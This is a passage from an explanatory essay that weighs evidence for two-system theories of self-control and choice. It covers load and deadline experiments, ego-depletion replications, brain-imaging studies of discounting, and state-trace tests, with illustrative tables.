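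Rand pooled 67 studies in 2016 and found that promoting intuition, by deadlines or other methods, increased cooperation when people had nothing to gain from cooperating, but not when they could benefit. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a smaller effect, which depended entirely on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion. Without those six, deadlines, load and fatigue had no detectable effect. Telling people to follow their emotions may also suggest to them that the experimenter hopes for generosity, so the six experiments are poor evidence about what people do when they cannot deliberate.

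Findings on risky choice under time pressure are also hard to summarise. Deck and colleagues found that people took fewer gambles when hurried, in a study where every gamble paid more on average than the sure sum. In 2013, Martin Kocher and colleagues found that time pressure didn't change attitudes to risk over gains but made people more cautious over losses. Under prospect theory, people seek risk over losses, so if that tendency came from System 1, time pressure should have strengthened it.

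### Fatigue

Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, so that using it for one purpose leaves less for the next, an effect they called ego depletion. In a 1998 experiment, they sat hungry students in front of freshly baked chocolate biscuits and radishes. Students allowed only the radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for those allowed the chocolate. A 2010 review of 83 published studies estimated the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

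Large replications have found almost no fatigue effect. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported a test of 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories. Half did a letter-spotting task that required them to suppress a habitual response, and half did an easier version. Everyone then did a second task that needed concentration. The effect on the second task was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported a further test of 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories that found an effect of 0.06. With an effect of 0.04, a shopper who takes cake half the time would take it about 52% of the time.

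These experiments measured concentration and persistence more than spending, but one replication looked at people's choice of dessert. In 2025, Vargo and colleagues repeated a 2011 study by Usta and Häubl and found no sign that the manipulation affected that choice, according to FORRT's *Self-Regulatory Strength and Consumers' Relinquishment of Decision Control*, an entry in a public record of replications.

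The replications matter for economists who treat willpower as a stock. Emre Ozdenoren, Stephen Salant and Dan Silverman modelled a consumer who has a cake to eat over time and a limited supply of willpower to stop her eating it too fast. Fudenberg and Levine's 2012 model also includes a stock of willpower. If a few minutes of effort have no measurable effect on later self-control, either the stock is very large compared with what that effort uses or it refills almost at once.

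A stock of willpower that refilled quickly would still solve the timing problem that led Fudenberg and Levine to add the stock, which was that two choices a second apart should have nearly the same outcome as two choices made at once. It would not easily explain why someone resists biscuits all evening and then eats them at midnight. The replications cast less doubt on the convex costs in their earlier model, because those costs concern demands on self-control at the same moment, such as holding digits in memory while resisting cake.

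### Telling a second system from noise

Load might simply make people choose less carefully. Their choices would then move towards an even split, because someone who usually picks salad would err mostly by picking cake. An experimenter who saw people choose cake more often under load would wrongly attribute the change to System 1. Mechera‑Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, warn that researchers may mistake extra errors for changes in preference in any experiment that lowers people's attention or motivation.

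In the public-goods game, it is especially easy to mistake errors for generosity. A selfish player does best by giving nothing, so any error she makes looks generous. María Recalde and colleagues argued that such errors probably produced the original effect of time pressure on cooperation.

Varying the price can help separate the explanations. Suppose an experimenter attaches money to one snack or the other, so that the cake's overall advantage to a shopper, x, ranges from strongly negative to strongly positive. Without load, she takes cake with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The table shows her choices if load has one of four effects. It may halve the influence of x (noise), make her pick at random a third of the time (slips), add 1 to the cake's advantage (a stronger pull), or let an impulse that always chooses cake take over a third of the time (takeover).

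| Cake's advantage, x | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load | 0% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 100% |
| Noise | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| Slips | 17% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| Stronger pull | 1% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 100% |
| Takeover | 33% | 41% | 67% | 92% | 100% |

At x = −2, noise, slips and a stronger pull all raise the share of cake from 12% to about a quarter, so an experiment at that price alone cannot distinguish them. At x = 0, noise and slips leave the share at 50%, whereas a pull or a takeover raises it. Extreme prices separate noise from slips, and a pull from a takeover. Slips and takeovers still make the shopper choose cake sometimes, however bad it becomes, but only slips also make her refuse cake when it is much the better option. If the share of cake rises at every price where it can rise, and never falls, carelessness is not the explanation.

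Most of the evidence is compatible with load only adding noise, which would move choices towards 50%. In Shiv and Fedorikhin's first experiment, load raised the share of people choosing cake over fruit salad from 41% to 63%, but the part of the rise above 50% could be due to chance. At Virginia Tech, load lowered the share of gambles over gains from 61% to 57% and raised the share over losses from 45% to 48%. Both changes are towards 50%, as noise predicts, but they are too small to be reliable. In Arkansas, load lowered the overall share of gambles from 53% to 47.6%, which is about one standard error below 50%.

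The exception is the impulsive students, who went from 40% to 84%. The 84% matches 16 students out of 19, and even with so few, the true share is unlikely to be below about 60%. Random noise in people's choices cannot take a group that far past an even split. Other simple habits could, such as distracted people taking whichever snack was closer. An experimenter could rule this out by swapping the positions of the cake and the salad.

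A single process could still explain a reliable shift towards cake at every price. In the drift-diffusion model, a person whose tally starts nearer to cake will also come to choose cake more than half the time as she lowers her threshold. A takeover by System 1 would be harder to explain this way, because a tally that weighs the price at all will rarely end at cake when the cake is far worse than the salad. To match the 33% in the table, a single-process theorist would have to suppose that the shopper doesn't weigh anything on a third of occasions, which is nearly what the dual-system theorist means by System 1.

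## Do brain scans and dimensional tests show two processes?

Experiments with cognitive load and deadlines do not establish how many processes there are, so some researchers have tried to count them more directly. Neuroscientists have looked for two sets of brain areas that value rewards differently, and mathematical psychologists have worked out how many underlying variables are needed to explain the data.

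### Money today, in the scanner

In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen published the best-known search for two systems in the brain. They proposed that separate systems produce the two factors in quasi-hyperbolic discounting, β (applied to everything after the present) and δ (applied for each period of delay). They expected emotional areas to produce the extra weight on the present and the lateral prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and calculation, to produce the steady discounting.

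Fourteen people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones while a scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen, which accompany brain activity. The amounts ranged from $5 to $40, and the earlier payment came that day, in two weeks or in a month. The ventral striatum, medial orbitofrontal cortex, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex were more active when one of the payments was available that day. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas, and areas that control vision and movement, were equally active whatever the dates. Of these, only the prefrontal and parietal areas became more active when the choice was difficult.

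Brain activity also differed with people's choices. When people could have had money that day but chose to wait, the prefrontal and parietal areas were more active than the four reward areas. When they took the early money, the two sets of areas were about equally active. The researchers concluded that two separate systems were involved.

They suggested that the prefrontal areas work out future benefits rather than restrain an impulse, because these areas were just as active when both payments were weeks away and there was little to resist. On that reading, the study supports two competing valuations more than it supports Fudenberg and Levine's costly self-control.

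A simpler explanation is that the reward areas track a single overall value. Money today is worth more than money later, so these areas would also be more active when money was available today. The researchers tried to rule this out by subtracting the effect of value, calculated with a constant discount rate of 7.5% a week, and their results held. But suppose a person values $20 in t weeks at 20/(1 + 0.25t), a hyperbolic formula that falls fast at first and slowly later. For her, a two-week delay reduces the value to about $13, while the constant rate puts it at about $17. The correction removes less than half of the drop, so an area that tracked her single valuation would still seem to respond specially to money today.

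### One value for every delay

In *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007), Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher gave people choices between $20 immediately and larger amounts later. They used each person's choices to estimate how steeply that person discounted delayed payments, and so how much each payment was worth to that person. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex tracked this value. The 2004 study had assigned all three areas to the system that prefers immediate rewards. If these areas responded only to immediate money, their activity should hardly have varied with the value of payments months away.

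Benhabib and Bisin examined the 2004 study and an earlier paper by Glimcher, Kable and Kenway Louie, who had argued that the 2004 results would appear if brain activity followed a single hyperbolic valuation. Benhabib and Bisin concluded that neither study could identify how many processes were at work, because neither had a formal model linking brain activity to choice. The theory of quasi-hyperbolic discounting does not require β and δ to come from separate processes. A correlation between activity and value also does not show how the brain arrived at that value.

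To illustrate the difficulty, suppose one process reduces a reward's value by 25% for each week of delay and another reduces it by 4%, and a person's overall valuation weights the first at 60% and the second at 40%. The table compares this valuation with the single hyperbolic one above.

| Delay of $20 | One hyperbolic valuation | Two processes combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 weeks | $13.33 | $14.12 |
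| 4 weeks | $10.00 | $10.59 |
| 12 weeks | $5.00 | $5.28 |
| 26 weeks | $2.67 | $2.77 |

The columns never differ by more than 80 cents, so a brain area that tracked the combined value would look almost exactly like one that tracked the single value. To show two processes, researchers would need to find a separate area tracking each component. They would also need a model of how the components combine, so that activity in both areas could predict choices that activity in either one alone could not.

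### Where the imaging evidence stands

The 2004 team tested its idea again in *Time discounting for primary rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues), with drinks in place of money. Thirsty people chose between small amounts of juice or water available a few minutes apart. The reward areas were again more active when a drink was available at once. When the earliest drink was ten minutes away, these areas were not more active for the earliest option. This fits a system that responds to immediate rewards, but it also fits a single valuation that falls steeply over the first few minutes.

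Two members of the team soon gave a more complicated account than a contest between two systems. In *Intertemporal choice*, a review of the field, Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein (2007) emphasised three mechanisms that sometimes compete: how people represent the options, the pleasure or dread of anticipation, and self-control.

Later work has mostly favoured a common value signal. According to a 2022 review of food choice, *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex encodes the value of rewards as different as food and money, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex modulates that signal when people exercise self-control. This would fit Fudenberg and Levine's model, in which the long-run self changes what the short-run self wants, but it would fit a single-process account equally well, with deliberation changing the inputs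 to one valuation.

Counting active brain areas is also a poor way to count systems. A 2020 experiment, *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area outside both sets of areas proposed in 2004, and found evidence that this area helps people wait by focusing their attention on future events. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice*, from 2024, summarises a model with five brain systems, for perception, memory, value, comparison and movement. If each distinct set of active areas counted as a system, people would have at least five. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, a 2025 study that recorded from single neurons, describes weighing and selecting options as highly distributed in its introduction.

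Some researchers still use the older picture despite this evidence. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, a 2012 review of decisions about costs and benefits, reported that researchers disagreed about what each brain area contributes to choices over time. Yet *Time Overestimation Devalues Future Rewards*, a 2026 study of brain waves, introduces dual-system theory as a parsimonious explanation of why people choose smaller, earlier rewards.

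### Counting variables

Dimensional tests do not require brain scans. Evans and Stanovich had relied on experiments in which time pressure strengthened belief bias and weakened the influence of logic. In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) argue that this pattern implies two processes only under the strong assumption that the share of people who accept an argument rises in a straight line with its apparent strength. That share cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so the same increase in strength must have less effect near those limits. Researchers can safely assume only that people never accept a stronger argument less often.

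State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber described in 1979, uses only that weaker assumption. The researcher plots one measure against another, with a point for each condition. For example, each point could represent one type of argument, with its acceptance rate under time pressure on one axis and its rate without time pressure on the other. If a single variable drives both measures in the same direction, anything that raises one cannot lower the other, so all the points must lie on one rising curve. If it drives them in opposite directions, the curve falls. If the points cannot lie on any such curve, explaining the data requires at least two variables.

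In the invented figures below, the hurried group could be compared with either of two unhurried groups.

| Argument | Hurried | Unhurried, group A | Unhurried, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, unbelievable | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Invalid, believable | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Valid, believable | 85% | 90% | 90% |

Hurrying reduces the effect of logic from 30 points in group A to 10 and increases the effect of belief from 40 points to 50. One variable, such as apparent strength, could explain both groups' results because they rank the four arguments in the same order, even though the change looks like System 1 taking over. Group B accepts the valid, unbelievable argument more often than the invalid, believable one, while the hurried group does the opposite, so no single measure of strength can produce both of these rankings.

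Real data contain noise, so Stephens, Matzke and Hayes found the set of points that best fit the data among those a single variable could produce. They then simulated how often chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large.

They applied the test 16 times to results from nine papers that Evans and Stanovich had cited as experimental evidence. Most of the papers did not report how much people's answers varied, so the researchers tried three plausible standard deviations of 10, 20 and 30 percentage points. At 10 points, six tests showed a need for more than one variable. At 20 or 30, none did. Similar experiments had standard deviations of 15 to 25 points, so assuming 10 favoured the two-process view. Three of the six positive results came from comparing beginners with experts in logic, a comparison that Evans and Stanovich had not used to argue for two types of thinking.

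The researchers also tested data from experiments on how people learn to sort images into categories, where some psychologists believe that a verbal system and a habit-like system compete. Only 10 of 63 data sets needed more than one variable. Chance alone would produce about three, so some of the ten may really need more than one.

These results weaken the case that Evans and Stanovich made, but they don't establish a single process. The test can show a lack of evidence for more than one variable, but it cannot measure support for just one. Some experiments were also poorly suited to the test. The one on time pressure and belief had four conditions, which left few chances for the order to change.

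Studies designed for the purpose reached a similar result. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, used a related method, signed difference analysis, to compare judgements of whether a conclusion is plausible with judgements of whether it must be true. They rejected every testable model with two dimensions of argument strength. The only testable model that fitted all three of their data sets had one dimension of strength and a separate threshold for each kind of judgement. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, varied memory load and decision time over three experiments, as dual-process theorists would recommend, and again found that one dimension was enough.

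### Dimensions are not systems

In 2014, the psychologist Gregory Ashby, who defends two systems of category learning, argued that state-trace analysis cannot do what its users want, because it fails to distinguish models with one parameter from models with several. John Dunn, Michael Kalish and Ben Newell replied that he had misunderstood the method's logic. Their reply is convincing about the number of variables, but whether the number of variables shows how many systems there are is a separate question.

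A single process can need two variables to describe it. In the drift-diffusion model, the shopper has one tally, but a weaker preference makes her slower and less accurate, while a higher threshold makes her slower and more accurate. If a researcher first weakened her preference and then raised her threshold, a plot of her accuracy against time would fall and then rise, so the test would indicate at least two variables. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) made the same point in *State-trace analysis*, where changing how fast a single simulated neural network learned was enough to produce more than one curve.

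Averaging across people can also create a second variable. If an experiment mixes people who have learned a task with people who haven't, a condition may change both the size of each group and how well it performs. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes describe a category-learning experiment whose results appeared to need two variables until researchers separated the successful learners from the others.

Conversely, two processes can vary along a single dimension. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the shopper's impulse takes one second and leads her to choose cake 90% of the time, while her deliberation takes three seconds and leads her to choose cake 40% of the time. If memory load changes only how often she acts on impulse, the results are as follows.

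| Choices made on impulse | Share of cake | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 2.4 s |
| 50% | 65% | 2.0 s |
| 70% | 75% | 1.6 s |

The points lie on a straight falling line, so the test detects one variable, the chance that impulse takes over, although two processes produced every row. Single-process theorists can fairly prefer a simpler model when the data don't require more, but their argument rests on parsimony.

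### Trying it on economic choices

Psychologists have tried state-trace analysis on choices between gambles. Groups of participants chose between each of 30 gambles and one of four fixed alternatives. If each gamble has one fixed utility, the order of the 30 by how often people choose them should be the same whichever alternative they are paired with. The order changed, so one fixed utility per gamble was not enough to explain the choices.

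A single process could explain the data, however. The data fitted a prediction of Decision Field Theory, a relative of the drift-diffusion model in which the noise depends on the pair of gambles. For example, suppose one gamble is worth 11 and is easy to compare with the alternative, with a noise of 1, while another is worth 12 but is harder to compare, with a noise of 4. Against an alternative worth 10, people would choose the first 84% of the time and the second 69%. Against one worth 11.5, they would choose the first 31% of the time and the second 55%. The order reverses even though the same process makes every choice. A rival model that mixed fixed utilities did not fit the data.

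Nobody appears to have used the method to test economists' models of temptation, and most existing experiments would not suit it. In the earlier table, which covered five levels of cake's overall advantage, cake was chosen more often as that advantage rose under every kind of load, including a takeover by impulse. Plotting choices under load against choices without it would therefore always give one curve. An experiment would have to vary temptation separately from price, for instance by showing people a real cake or a photograph of one. Without load, people might choose a cheap cake in a photograph more often than an expensive real one, and under load do the reverse. That would rule out a single measure of how attractive each cake was, but it would not rule out a single process, because one process that gave less weight to price under load would produce the same reversal.
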